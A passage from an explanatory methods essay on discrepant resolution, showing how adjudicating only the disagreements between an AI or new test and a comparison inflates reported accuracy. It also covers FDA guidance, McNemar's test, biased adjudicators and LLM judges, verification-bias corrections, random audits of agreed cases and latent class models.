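The two tests disagree on nine people. The adjudicator, a reference standard that makes no errors in this example, agrees with the new test on eight and with the comparison test on one. The investigators correct the comparison test's results for those eight people and change nothing else. Their revised table has one disagreement, so apparent agreement rises from 211 of 220 people to 219.

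The revised table does not show seven errors that both tests made. Six people have the condition although both tests were negative, and one does not have it although both were positive. The next table compares the new test's true performance with the figures investigators would calculate before and after revising the labels.

| Measure of the new test | True value | Before resolution | After resolution |
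|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| Specificity | 99.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy | 96.4% | 95.9% | 99.5% |

Overall accuracy is inflated by 7 out of 220, or 3.2 points, as the formula predicts. Sensitivity is inflated far more, by 11.5 points, because six of the seven shared errors fall among the 51 people who have the condition. The new test misses seven of these people, but the revised table shows only one miss. Resolution brings specificity closer to the truth. But for anyone deciding whether to rely on a negative result, the original sensitivity figure is a much better guide than the revised one, although it is also too high.

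The FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparison test. It recommends that companies not use the revised labels to calculate sensitivity, specificity or even agreement, and that they leave the revised table out of their final analysis. They should report the original table, describe the comparison test and give positive and negative percent agreement with confidence intervals. The agency sees no statistical need to retest the disagreements, but a company that retests them anyway should report the adjudicator's results separately and mark the agreed cases as not checked.

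According to the FDA guidance, resolving disagreements with a test that is not a reference standard can provide little or no usable information about the new test's performance, and repeating either of the original tests provides none. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone, even with a reference standard, so investigators must also check at least some of the cases where the two tests agree.

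These are recommendations, and they cover only diagnostic tests that companies submit to the agency and that have two possible results. They don't cover a language model that copies data from trial reports, but its accuracy figures can contain the same error.

### Two laboratory studies from 2026

Laboratories still retest disagreements, but they differ in what they do with the results. Two recent studies evaluated tests that look for many respiratory infections in a single swab, and both used a version of the BioFire Respiratory Panel 2.1 for comparison.

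*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (Tai, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared a new panel for 22 viruses and bacteria with BioFire on 1,482 specimens. An independent laboratory that did not know the original results retested the disagreements with a third panel. The researchers reported the retest results but did not use them to change any labels or decide which panel was wrong, reasoning that a test applied only to disagreements was not a reference standard. Their main results are positive and negative percent agreement with BioFire, as the FDA recommends.

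The new panel's manufacturer paid for the study, but the study did not relabel results. Relabelling could have raised the panel's agreement figures but not lowered them. The protocol required at least 90% positive agreement for each infection, with the lower end of the confidence interval at 80% or more, and 95% positive agreement for the virus that causes COVID-19. Twelve of the 22 targets met all the criteria. Seven others had at least 90% positive agreement but too few positive specimens for a narrow enough confidence interval, and three had no positive specimens.

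The researchers also point out that the third panel tested older material, since the retest had to wait for both original results. If a specimen contained only a trace of a virus, storage might have destroyed the trace by then. An adjudicator can therefore be less reliable than the tests it is judging.

*Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (Pryce, Haygarth and colleagues, 2026) compared a new test, RespiV, with BioFire on 2,000 swabs at a hospital laboratory in Western Australia. When the two disagreed on influenza A, influenza B, respiratory syncytial virus or the COVID-19 virus, the researchers retested the swab with a third product, Xpert. They counted the result given by at least two of the three tests as correct, and scored both RespiV and BioFire against it.

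The researchers ran Xpert only on specimens where RespiV and BioFire disagreed. Where those two agreed, their two votes were already a majority, and the specimen got no third test. This two-of-three vote is therefore discrepant resolution with a different name for the result.

The study's tables show 64 disagreements among the 8,000 pairs of results for the four viruses, so RespiV matched BioFire on 99.2% of the pairs. After resolution, each test matched the consensus on 99.6%. The change was larger for positive results. RespiV detected 92.0% of the infections that BioFire found and 97.7% of those in the consensus.

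A higher score can mean little, because a test's score can rise even when most disagreements are resolved against it. For influenza A, RespiV and BioFire disagreed on 20 swabs, and Xpert matched BioFire on 15 of them. RespiV's positive agreement still rose from 92.0% to 98.6%, and its negative agreement stayed at 99.3%. The five RespiV results that Xpert matched no longer counted as errors, and the other 15 had already been counted as errors.

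The consensus may also have been wrong in some of those 15. In 14 of them, RespiV had found influenza A and both other tests had not. When Pryce and colleagues sequenced the genetic material that RespiV copied from these swabs, all 14 sequences matched influenza A. The swabs may have contained too little virus for the other tests to detect reliably. However, RespiV was positive again on only one of the 13 swabs with enough material for a repeat, and sequencing can't rule out contamination as the source of the material it identifies.

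Nobody used Xpert to check the 7,648 pairs in which both tests were negative. If 10 of these were missed infections, RespiV's positive agreement would fall from 97.7% to 94.6%, and if 1% were, it would fall to about 78%. The study gives no evidence that both tests missed that many infections, but its method could not have detected them. The study also reports the original comparison alongside the consensus scores, so readers can see how much of the improvement came from relabelling.

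## What disagreements alone can show about who is better

Discrepant resolution inflates the reported accuracy of both the AI and the expert, by the same amount on yes/no questions. If the adjudicator makes no mistakes, the AI's reported lead is (a + b + d) − (a + c + d), or b − c, which is also its true lead. In the 1,000-case example, that is 3.0 points.

Investigators can therefore use disagreements to judge whether an AI or an expert performs better, but not how well either one performs. Whether they can rank the two this way depends on which measure of performance they compare, and depends heavily on the adjudicator.

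### Whether the lead could be luck

An AI that is no better than an expert will sometimes win more disagreements by luck. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, shows how surprising a split would be if the two were equally accurate. Each disagreement would then be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b and c as numbers of cases, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

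For 90 wins against 60, the statistic is (90 − 60)²/(90 + 60), or 6.0. The p-value is about 0.014, meaning that two equally accurate sides would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.4% of the time. An exact calculation, which treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss, gives 1.8%. The choice of calculation occasionally determines whether a result falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. For one pair of language models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the approximate p-value was 0.049 and the exact one 0.054.

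The test uses only the cases where the two sides disagree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares a repair method called DRAGO with a plain language model on 20 problems. Only DRAGO is right on 8, only the plain model is right on 1, both are right on 7, and both are wrong on 4. DRAGO leads by 7 problems, or 35 percentage points, and the exact p-value for 8 against 1 is 0.039. If both methods had failed on all 11 problems where they agreed, the lead and the p-value would be the same, but DRAGO's accuracy would be 40% instead of 75%.

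The p-value doesn't depend on the total number of cases either. A split of 90 to 60 gives a p-value of 0.014 whether it comes from 1,000 cases or 100,000, but the AI's lead is 3.0 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 0.03 with 100,000. Investigators therefore need to report the lead as well, preferably with a confidence interval. For the 1,000-case example, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points.

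When two contenders are almost equally good, it can take a very large number of cases to tell which is better. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, a Mistral model and Llama 3 8B split 241 disagreements 121 to 120. If that margin reflected a real difference, detecting it would take about 2.4 million questions.

### Who finds more and who raises more false alarms

In the mammography study described earlier, the AI found more cancers than the consultants but raised more false alarms. McNemar's test on all the disagreements together does not show this trade-off. The AI was right in 174 and the consultants in 145, which gives a statistic of only 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.10. Among women with cancer, the AI was right in 157 disagreements and the consultants in 66. Among women without cancer, the AI was right in 17 and the consultants in 79. Tested separately, these two groups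 give statistics of 37 and 40. Both p-values are below 0.001, so if the readings were independent, luck is a very poor explanation for either difference.

In *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997) express such a trade-off as the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive. In the mammography study, the AI produced 62 more false positives than the consultants and found 91 more cancers, a ratio of 0.68. Chock and colleagues warn that the ratio depends on how common the condition is. At least 223 of the study's roughly 2,000 readings involved a cancer, whereas fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer in ordinary screening. If cancer were only a tenth as common as in the study, and the AI and the consultants read the images just as well, the AI would produce more than seven extra false positives for each extra cancer it found.

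Researchers who evaluate screening tests often compare two tests by dividing one's sensitivity by the other's. *Comparison of the accuracy of two tests with a confirmatory procedure* (1997) calls this ratio the relative sensitivity and defines the relative false-positive rate in the same way. Both sensitivities have the same denominator, the number of people with the condition, so their ratio is just the number of true cases one test finds divided by the number the other finds. Researchers can therefore calculate it without knowing how many cases both tests missed.

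They do need to check everyone whom either test flags, including the people whom both flag, which is more work than judging only the disagreements. In the FDA's 220-person example, the two tests flag 49 people between them. Checking all 49 shows that the new test found 44 people with the condition and the comparison test found 40, for a relative sensitivity of 1.10. The true sensitivities, 86.3% and 78.4%, have the same ratio. The new test raised one false alarm and the comparison test four, so the relative false-positive rate is 0.25. Six people with the condition tested negative on both, but they affect neither ratio.

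*Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) describes a study that compared Pap smears with a test for human papillomavirus on swabs that women collected themselves. Doctors performed colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, on every woman who was positive on at least one test. The researchers could not calculate either test's sensitivity or specificity, but could estimate the two ratios.

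If investigators assume, without checking, that everyone flagged by both tests has the condition, they count any shared false positives as true cases for both tests. This adds the same number to the top and bottom of the relative sensitivity, which pulls it towards 1. The effect can be large for a rare condition. Suppose 20 people in a group of 20,000 are infected. The new test finds 16 of them and the old test finds 12, so the relative sensitivity is 1.33. If both tests also flag the same 100 uninfected people and nobody checks them, the ratio falls to 116/112, or 1.04.

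The relative false-positive rate moves away from 1 instead, because each test's count of false alarms drops by the same number. In the FDA example, the tests share one false alarm. If nobody discovers it, the new test's count drops from one to zero and the other test's from four to three.

These ratios can't be turned back into ordinary sensitivities without knowing how much disease all the tests missed. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* reports on a study that gave women three tests and checked only those who were positive on at least one. The investigators reasoned that almost no woman who was negative on all three would have the disease, so they mostly reported absolute figures. They had planned for more than 25,500 women, 0.8% of them (about 204) with disease, and for an increase in sensitivity from 60% to 80%. If the three tests together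 had missed another 25 cases, about one per 1,000 women screened, a sensitivity of 80% would really be 71%, but the ratio between two tests' sensitivities would not change.

For some decisions, investigators only need to check one kind of disagreement. If a hospital plans to run an AI on scans that doctors have already cleared, the AI can change the result only for patients it flags. Checking those patients shows how many true and false positives the AI adds. Bossuyt and colleagues recommend this design for positron emission tomography, an expensive scan that doctors may give to cancer patients whose ordinary scans show no spread.

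### Measures that depend on the agreed cases

Agreed cases cancel when investigators subtract one accuracy from another, but they don't cancel for some other measures, including F1, which machine-learning researchers often report. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. It equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of actual positives and flagged cases. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that which of two classifiers has the higher F1 can depend on the cases where they agree.

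In their example, two classifiers label ten items, four of which are positive. They disagree on three items, which the first calls positive and the second calls negative. Only one of these is actually positive, so the second classifier gets one more right. They agree on the other seven, calling three positive and four negative, and the remaining three actual positives are among these seven. If those are the three that both classifiers called positive, the first has an F1 score of 0.80 and the second leads with 0.86. If both classifiers missed all three, the first leads with 0.20 and the second scores 0. The second classifier is more accurate by ten percentage points in both cases.

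This can happen with real classifiers. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues analysed 3,200 pairs, each tested on 500 cases. In the 28 test sets they reserved, the right answers to the disagreements did not rule out a lead of at least 0.01 in F1 for either classifier in about a fifth of pairs, on average. Also knowing the total number of positives reduced that to about a tenth. If both classifiers flag the same number of cases, however, the disagreements settle which has the higher F1.

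A similar problem arises when investigators care most about the group of people for whom a system works worst, as *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) points out. Suppose an AI and an expert read the same 100 scans from each of two hospitals. They disagree on six scans from the first hospital, and the AI is right on all six. They disagree on four from the second, and the expert is right on all four. If they share no errors, the AI's error rate at its worse hospital is 4% and the expert's is 6%. If both also misread ten other scans from the second hospital, these rates rise to 14% and 10%. The disagreements are identical in both cases, but the AI does better by this measure only in the first.

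### When the adjudicator makes mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the adjudicator is always right. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) argue in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* that it need not be. To learn whether a new test is better than the current standard, they argue, researchers should look at the cases where the two disagree and settle them with a "fair umpire", a test that can tell sick people from healthy ones and favours neither test. The umpire can also be a later event, such as the course of the patient's illness or the response to treatment.

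What fairness requires depends on e1 and e2, the shares of the AI's and the expert's correct answers that the adjudicator wrongly rejects. On a yes/no question, each wrong rejection takes a win from one side and gives it to the other. The AI therefore wins (1 − e1)b + e2c of the cases, the expert wins (1 − e2)c + e1b, and the AI's apparent lead is

(1 − 2e1)b − (1 − 2e2)c.

If both error rates equal e, this simplifies to (1 − 2e)(b − c). Errors equally common in both directions shrink the lead but do not reverse it, as long as e is below one half. In the 1,000-case example, an adjudicator who errs 10% of the time either way would give the AI 87 wins and the expert 63 on average. The lead falls from 3.0 points to 2.4, and McNemar's statistic falls from 6.0 to 3.84, right at the 0.05 threshold. Even errors that favor neither side can therefore easily make a real difference look like chance.

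An AI can appear better than an equally accurate expert if the adjudicator wrongly rejects the expert's correct answers more often than the AI's. Suppose the two disagree on 100 of 1,000 cases, and each is right in 50 of those disagreements. The adjudicator wrongly rejects 5% of the AI's correct answers and 35% of the expert's. On average, the AI then wins 47.5 of the disagreements it got right and 17.5 of those the expert got right, for a total of 65 out of 100.

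That is an apparent lead of 3.0 points, the same as the real lead in the earlier example. McNemar's statistic is 9.0, with a p-value of about 0.003, so the false lead looks more convincing than the real one. A larger study would make it look more convincing still. The test can rule out luck but not a biased adjudicator.

Bias can also reverse a real lead. If the adjudicator in the 1,000-case example wrongly rejects 40% of the AI's correct answers and 10% of the expert's, the expert wins 90 disagreements and the AI 60, when the true counts are the reverse. With those error rates, the AI would have to be right in four times as many disagreements as the expert to appear equally accurate.

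An investigator who sees only the verdicts cannot tell these situations apart. In all four rows of the next table, the AI wins 65 of 100 disagreements.

| AI right | Expert right | e1 | e2 | AI's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 35 | 0% | 0% | 65 |
| 75 | 25 | 20% | 20% | 65 |
| 50 | 50 | 5% | 35% | 65 |
| 40 | 60 | 5% | 45% | 65 |

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that when a language model judges pairs of answers, quality and the judge's preference for a style of presentation are "perfectly confounded" in the comparisons alone. Separating them requires either an assumption or some trusted labels.

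Even a rough limit on the adjudicator's bias can be enough to show who is better, though. If the AI wins a share w of the disagreements, it is actually right on more than half of them as long as e2 is below 2w − 1. If the AI wins 65 of 100, the expert's supporters would have to show that the adjudicator wrongly rejects at least 30% of the expert's correct answers. For 90 wins in 150, the figure is 20%. These figures ignore chance variation, so a small study needs a wider margin.

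A simulation in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* showed the same pattern when investigators applied an imperfect reference to every case. The estimated difference between two tests was usually fairly close to the true difference. It was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not. This might happen when an AI judge shares training data or tendencies with the AI being tested.

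A judge's error rate can differ between the systems it compares. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one language model grade two others' answers to mathematics questions. The two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the raw grades put the wrong model ahead by 4.6 points. The judge graded each answer separately, so the formula for disagreements does not apply directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that uncorrected verdicts could also change the ranking of six chatbots.

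### Why a win rate is not an accuracy

Fiedler distinguishes a model's win rate from its accuracy, and the two can differ widely. If an AI wins 90 disagreements with experts, loses 60 and agrees with them on 850 other cases, its win rate is 60%. Its accuracy across all 1,000 cases could be anywhere from 9%, if both sides were wrong on every agreed case, to 94%, if both were right on every one.

An AI with a higher win rate isn't necessarily more accurate. The next table compares three AI systems with the same expert, who is right on 859 of 1,000 cases. The adjudicator makes no mistakes.

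| System | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the expert right | Both wrong | AI's win rate | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 799 | 90 | 60 | 51 | 60% | 88.9% |
| AI that agrees more often | 849 | 40 | 10 | 101 | 80% | 88.9% |
| Near-copy of the expert | 859 | 10 | 0 | 131 | 100% | 86.9% |

The near-copy wins all ten of its disagreements with the expert but is the least accurate of the three systems because it repeats the expert's other 131 mistakes. The other two systems are equally accurate, but one has a much higher win rate because it disagrees with the expert less often.

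The lead equals 2w − 1, where w is the win rate, multiplied by the share of all cases on which the two sides disagree. This gives 0.2 × 15%, or 3.0 points, for the original AI, and 1 × 1%, or 1.0 point, for the near-copy. Readers cannot calculate the lead if a study publishes only the win rate.

Disagreements also make both sides look worse than they are. When two sides disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one is right, so their accuracy rates on the disagreements add up to 100%. The expert in the original example is right on 85.9% of all cases but only 40% of the disagreements. The accuracy figures in the 2026 data-extraction protocol will measure only how the teams do on disputed items, so a team could score 60% and still have copied nearly all of its data correctly.

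### When both sides can be wrong in different ways

McNemar's test still works for questions with many possible answers, but investigators have to sort the cases by who was right, because two different answers can both be wrong. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does this for a Yiddish language model and Llama 3.1 8B on lemmatization, the task of reducing a word to its dictionary form. The analysis excludes every word that both models got wrong and compares how many words each model got right that the other got wrong.

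In the earlier version of the 1,000-case example with 20 identical wrong answers and 31 different ones, the adjudicator receives 181 disagreements. If the adjudicator is always right and can reject both answers, the AI wins 90, the expert wins 60, and both are wrong in the other 31. The AI's lead is still 3.0 percentage points, and McNemar's statistic is still 6.0.

An adjudicator who has to pick a winner can distort the AI's lead even without rejecting a correct answer. If the AI's wrong answers sound more plausible and the adjudicator prefers them in 26 of the 31 cases where both are wrong, the AI wins 116 disagreements and the expert 65, and the lead grows from 3.0 points to 5.1. If the adjudicator instead prefers the expert's wrong answers in 26 of those cases, the lead shrinks to 0.9 points.

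Letting the adjudicator reject both answers also reduces the effect of some mistakes. On a yes/no question, wrongly rejecting the expert's answer gives the AI a win. With more options, an adjudicator may misread a trial report and write down a third answer, so neither side wins. In the earlier example, the AI and the expert are equally good, but the adjudicator wrongly rejects 5% of the AI's correct answers and 35% of the expert's. If every mistaken rejection produces a third answer, the AI wins 47.5 disagreements on average and the expert 32.5. The AI's false lead is then 1.5 points instead of 3.0, because the expert still loses credit for 17.5 correct answers but the AI no longer gains it.

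## Correcting the bias by checking agreed cases or modelling the errors

Resolved disagreements can show how much more accurate an AI is than an expert, but calculating either one's accuracy also requires an estimate of d, the share of cases that both get wrong. Investigators can estimate d by having an adjudicator check some of the agreed cases, or by calculating it from assumptions about how errors arise. The calculation takes less of the adjudicator's time, but many of these methods in effect assume that the AI and the expert share few errors, which is what investigators need to find out.

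### Cases that nobody checks and cases checked in different ways

Verification bias arises when the results under evaluation influence which cases get checked, or how. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two forms. In partial verification, some patients never get the reference test. If a PET scan shows a suspicious spot, for example, doctors can biopsy it, but if the scan is clear, they have no site to biopsy.

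In differential verification, everyone gets checked, but not all by the same method. One study of a bedside test for elbow fractures planned X-rays for patients with a positive result and a telephone call after 7 to 10 days for those with a negative one. Unless the call raised concerns, the investigators assumed no significant fracture. However, 181 patients with negative results had an X-ray, in breach of the protocol. de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone with a negative result. By that estimate, the share of negative results that were correct was below the 97% that the test needed to reach.

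Discrepant resolution is partial verification when investigators score the AI and the expert only on the disagreements. It is differential verification when they also count every agreed case as correct, because the adjudicator's answer is then the reference for the disagreements and the expert's answer is the reference for everything else.

Cancer screening trials have a similar problem. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased when reporting the results*, analyse trials that count a woman as healthy if her screening tests are negative and no cancer appears during follow-up. In one trial they cite, both screening tests missed the same 81 of 335 cancers, which the investigators found only because they had planned an extra follow-up period. Without that period, a test that detected half of the 335 cancers would have appeared to detect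 about two-thirds.

### Correcting for cases that nobody checked

Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction for partial verification in 1983. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, derives it from Bayes' rule. Let T+ and T− stand for a positive and a negative test result, and D+ for having the disease. Sensitivity is P(T+ | D+), the probability of a positive result in someone who has the disease. Bayes' rule rewrites it as

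P(T+ | D+) = P(D+ | T+)P(T+) / [P(D+ | T+)P(T+) + P(D+ | T−)P(T−)].

Everyone took the test, so researchers know P(T+) and P(T−). They estimate P(D+ | T+) from the checked patients who tested positive, and P(D+ | T−) from those who tested negative.

In Alonzo's example, 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a test with a sensitivity of 80% is positive for 170 people and negative for 830. Researchers check all 170 positives and find 80 cases, but they check only 83 of the negatives and find 2. The test detected 80 of the 82 cases they found, which suggests a sensitivity of 98%. Because they checked only a tenth of the negatives and found 2 cases, all the negatives would contain about 20, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 80 out of 100, or 80%.

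The correction assumes that the decision to check a patient depends only on results the researchers recorded. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 people with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under exertion. Doctors confirmed or ruled out coronary disease in 50 of the 80 patients with positive scans and in 28 of the 407 with negative ones. The scan's sensitivity was 74.1% among the patients they checked and 24.0% after the correction.

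The corrected sensitivity of 24.0% depends on the 28 checked patients with negative scans being typical of all 407. Fifteen of the 28 had coronary disease, which is a lot for people with a negative scan, so doctors may have chosen to check patients who worried them for other reasons. If so, 24.0% is too low. With no assumption about the unchecked patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 9.8% to 83.0%.

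Researchers can get the same correction by weighting. If π is the probability that a case with given results gets checked, each checked case counts 1/π times:

sensitivity = (sum of 1/π over checked cases with D+ and T+) / (sum of 1/π over checked cases with D+).

In Alonzo's first example, π is 1 for positives and 0.1 for negatives. The 80 detected cases count once each and the 2 missed cases count ten times each, which again gives 80/(80 + 20).

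Discrepant resolution fully meets the assumption, since the two recorded answers alone determine whether a case goes to the adjudicator. The correction still fails because agreed cases are never checked, so their probability of being checked, π, is zero and 1/π is undefined. The Bayes version fails for the same reason, since it requires the share of agreed answers that are wrong and nobody has checked any of them. Collecting more disagreements would not fix either version. The elbow study could be corrected only because 181 people had X-rays that the protocol did not call for.

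### Checking a random sample of the agreed cases

Investigators can correct the bias by giving every agreed case some chance of being checked. Suppose those in the 1,000-case example send the adjudicator all 150 disagreements and a random 100 of the 850 agreed cases. The adjudicator, who makes no mistakes, finds that 6 of the 100 agreed answers are wrong. This implies about 51 shared errors among the 850 agreed cases, leaving 799 correct. The AI's estimated accuracy is then (799 + 90)/1,000, or 88.9%, and the expert's is (799 + 60)/1,000, or 85.9%.

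A different 100 cases might have contained 3 errors or 10. If n is the number of agreed cases checked and r is the share of them that are wrong, the standard error from this sampling is

(share of cases that are agreed) × √(r(1 − r)/n) = 0.85 × √(0.06 × 0.94/100),

or about 2 points. An exact 95% interval for the share of wrong answers runs from 2.2% to 12.6%, so there could be anywhere from 19 to 107 shared errors, and the AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 83.3% to 92.1%. That is a wide range, but it is centred in the right place, unlike the narrow interval around 94.0% that discrepant resolution gives.

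None of this uncertainty affects the AI's lead, which is 3.0 points whether the audit finds 3 errors or 10.

The number of checks needed depends very little on the size of the study, so having many cases is hardly a reason to skip the audit. An investigator with 100,000 cases, 85% of them agreed, still gets a standard error of about 2 points from 100 checks and about 1 point from 400.

An audit that finds no errors only limits how high the error rate could be. After 100 checks without an error, up to 3% of the agreed answers, or 25 out of 850, could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 checks without an error. A claim that an AI is 99% accurate therefore needs a much larger audit than a claim that it is 85% accurate.

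Hawkins and colleagues worked out the estimates and standard errors for this design in their 1999 report and published a version in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2001. They credit Meier (1998) with the idea of checking a random sample of agreed cases. In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, they apply an error-free third test to 200 specimens from each combination of results.

| New test | Established test | Specimens | Checked | Checked specimens with the condition |
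|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 1,800 | 200 | 95% |
| positive | negative | 600 | 200 | 40% |
| negative | positive | 200 | 200 | 15% |
| negative | negative | 400 | 200 | 15% |

Scaling each row up to its full size gives a sensitivity of 95.6%, compared with 90% when the established test is treated as correct. By their calculation, these 800 checks are as informative as checking about 1,450 specimens without first sorting them by result. Sorting helps because it shows where the uncertain cases are.

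Umemneku Chikere and colleagues are more cautious and say that further research is needed on whether such designs remove the bias. If the sample is random and the adjudicator makes no mistakes, then mathematically the only bias left is a slight one from small samples, so any serious doubt must concern those two conditions.

How to divide the adjudicator's time depends on what the investigators want to claim. Suppose the adjudicator in the 1,000-case example can review 250 cases. If the investigators care only about the AI's accuracy, reviewing about 180 agreed cases and 70 disagreements, both chosen at random, gives a sampling standard error of 1.5 points. Reviewing 100 agreed cases and all 150 disagreements gives 1.9 points. But skipping 80 disagreements would add a standard error of 1.3 points to the estimate of the AI's lead, which is only 3.0 points. Investigators who want to claim that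 the AI is better should therefore review every disagreement first.

Random audits estimate a test's sensitivity poorly when the condition is rare. In the earlier example of 20,000 people with 20 infections, both tests missed the same two infections, which were hidden among nearly 20,000 people with two negative results. A random check of 1,000 of those people would have about a 10% chance of including either one. Investigators can improve the odds by checking suspicious cases more often, as long as they set each case's probability of being checked in advance and weight the results accordingly. If they check half of the agreed cases in which the AI reported low confidence and a twentieth of the rest, each error found in the first group counts as two and each error found in the second counts as 20.

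### When the checker makes mistakes

An audit also needs a reliable checker, because most agreed answers are correct and even a low rate of wrongful rejection adds many false errors. Rogan and Gladen solved a similar problem in 1978, for researchers who use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Let θ be the true share of people with the disease and p the share whom the test flags. The test flags some people correctly and others wrongly, so

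p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the audit, the "disease" is a wrong agreed answer. Suppose the adjudicator catches 90% of wrong agreed answers and wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones. If 6 of 100 agreed answers fail the check, the estimated share of agreed answers that are wrong is (0.06 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 4.5%. This lowers the estimated number of shared errors from 51 to about 39 and raises the AI's estimated accuracy to 90.1%. If the adjudicator instead wrongly rejects 6% of correct answers, the formula gives zero, since the adjudicator's mistakes could account for all six failures.

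A second specialist can review those six cases in an afternoon. This would catch most of the wrongful rejections, but not any shared errors that the adjudicator missed among the other 94.

### Estimating accuracy with no right answers at all

Some statistical methods can, under certain conditions, estimate error rates without an adjudicator or any other source of definitive answers. Walter and Irwig (1988) review such methods in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. The best known are latent class models, which treat the right answer as a hidden variable and estimate the error rates that best explain the pattern of observed answers.

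The data must provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. On a yes/no question, an AI and an expert can give four combinations of answers, but only three of the shares are independent because all four add up to 1. The five unknowns are the share of cases where the right answer is "yes" and each side's sensitivity and specificity. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that adding a second group of cases can provide enough numbers, if "yes" is the right answer more often in one group than the other and the error rates are the same in both. Adding a third party who answers every question can also provide enough.

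| Design | Independent numbers in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, one group of cases | 3 | 5 |
| Two parties, two groups of cases | 6 | 6 |
| Three parties, one group of cases | 7 | 7 |

These counts assume conditional independence, meaning that, for a given right answer, an error by one party doesn't make an error by another more likely. If the AI and the expert tend to make the same mistakes, the model treats their extra agreement as evidence that both are accurate.

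The 1,000-case example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the right answers are "yes" and each party errs equally often on "yes" and "no" cases. The AI is right 88.9% of the time and the expert 85.9%. Both are wrong on 51 cases, compared with about 16 if their errors were independent. A third party, who is right 80% of the time and errs independently of both, also answers all 1,000 cases.

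Let c be twice a party's accuracy minus 1, and x twice the rate at which two parties agree, minus 1. If errors are independent, x for any pair equals the product of their two values of c. The AI's value is therefore

c = √(x for AI and expert × x for AI and third party / x for expert and third party).

The observed agreement rates of 85.0%, 73.3% and 71.5% give c = √(0.70 × 0.467/0.431) ≈ 0.871, so the AI's estimated accuracy is 93.5%. The same calculation gives 90.2% for the expert and 76.8% for the third party.

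Discrepant resolution with a perfect adjudicator would give the AI 94.0% and the expert 91.0%. The latent class model removes hardly any of the inflation, and it also underestimates the accuracy of the one party with independent errors. The data could not be used to detect the problem, because the model has seven unknowns and can fit the seven numbers in the data exactly.

Statisticians have built latent class models that allow for correlated errors. With three parties, allowing two of them to have correlated errors adds two unknowns, one for cases where the right answer is "yes" and one for cases where it is "no", which leaves more unknowns than the data can determine. More parties or outside information can help. But Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different kinds of correlation all fit the data well while producing different sensitivities and specificities. Choosing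 between them therefore requires other evidence, such as a set of cases with known answers.

### How the methods compare

*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives formulas for the error in several of these methods. In its main example, a new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 10% of people have the condition. Two other tests each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. If all errors are independent, the formulas give the following estimates for the new test.

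| Reference for the new test | Sensitivity (true value 90%) | Specificity (true value 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| First available test alone | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Positive if either available test is positive | 49.1% | 88.5% |
| Positive only if both available tests are positive | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| Discrepant resolution, second test as adjudicator | 93.8% | 89.5% |
| Latent class model with all three tests | 90.0% | 90.0% |

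The latent class model is exactly right because its assumption holds, and discrepant resolution comes next closest. Subtil and colleagues found much the same when they varied the tests' accuracy and the share of people with the condition, and were surprised that such a heavily criticized method did so well. Discrepant resolution benefits here because the established test is very poor and errors are rarely shared.

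Correlated errors change which method is more accurate. If their errors were independent, the new test and the first available test would both wrongly flag 0.5% of healthy people. If they both wrongly flag 4.5% instead, using the first test alone gives the correct sensitivity of 90.0%, while discrepant resolution gives 96.9%. The first test's false alarms make the new test look worse, and the shared false alarms happen to cancel that out. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* also questions the view that correlated errors always make a test look better than it is.

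No method in the comparison was consistently best when errors were correlated. Subtil and colleagues suggest that discrepant resolution might suit fields where overestimating performance does little harm. A study meant to show that an AI outperforms doctors does not fit that description well.

### Certifying a superhuman model from agreement alone

Xu and colleagues took another approach in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. They calculate an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, rather than estimating either accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the annotator's upper bound, they certify the model as superhuman.

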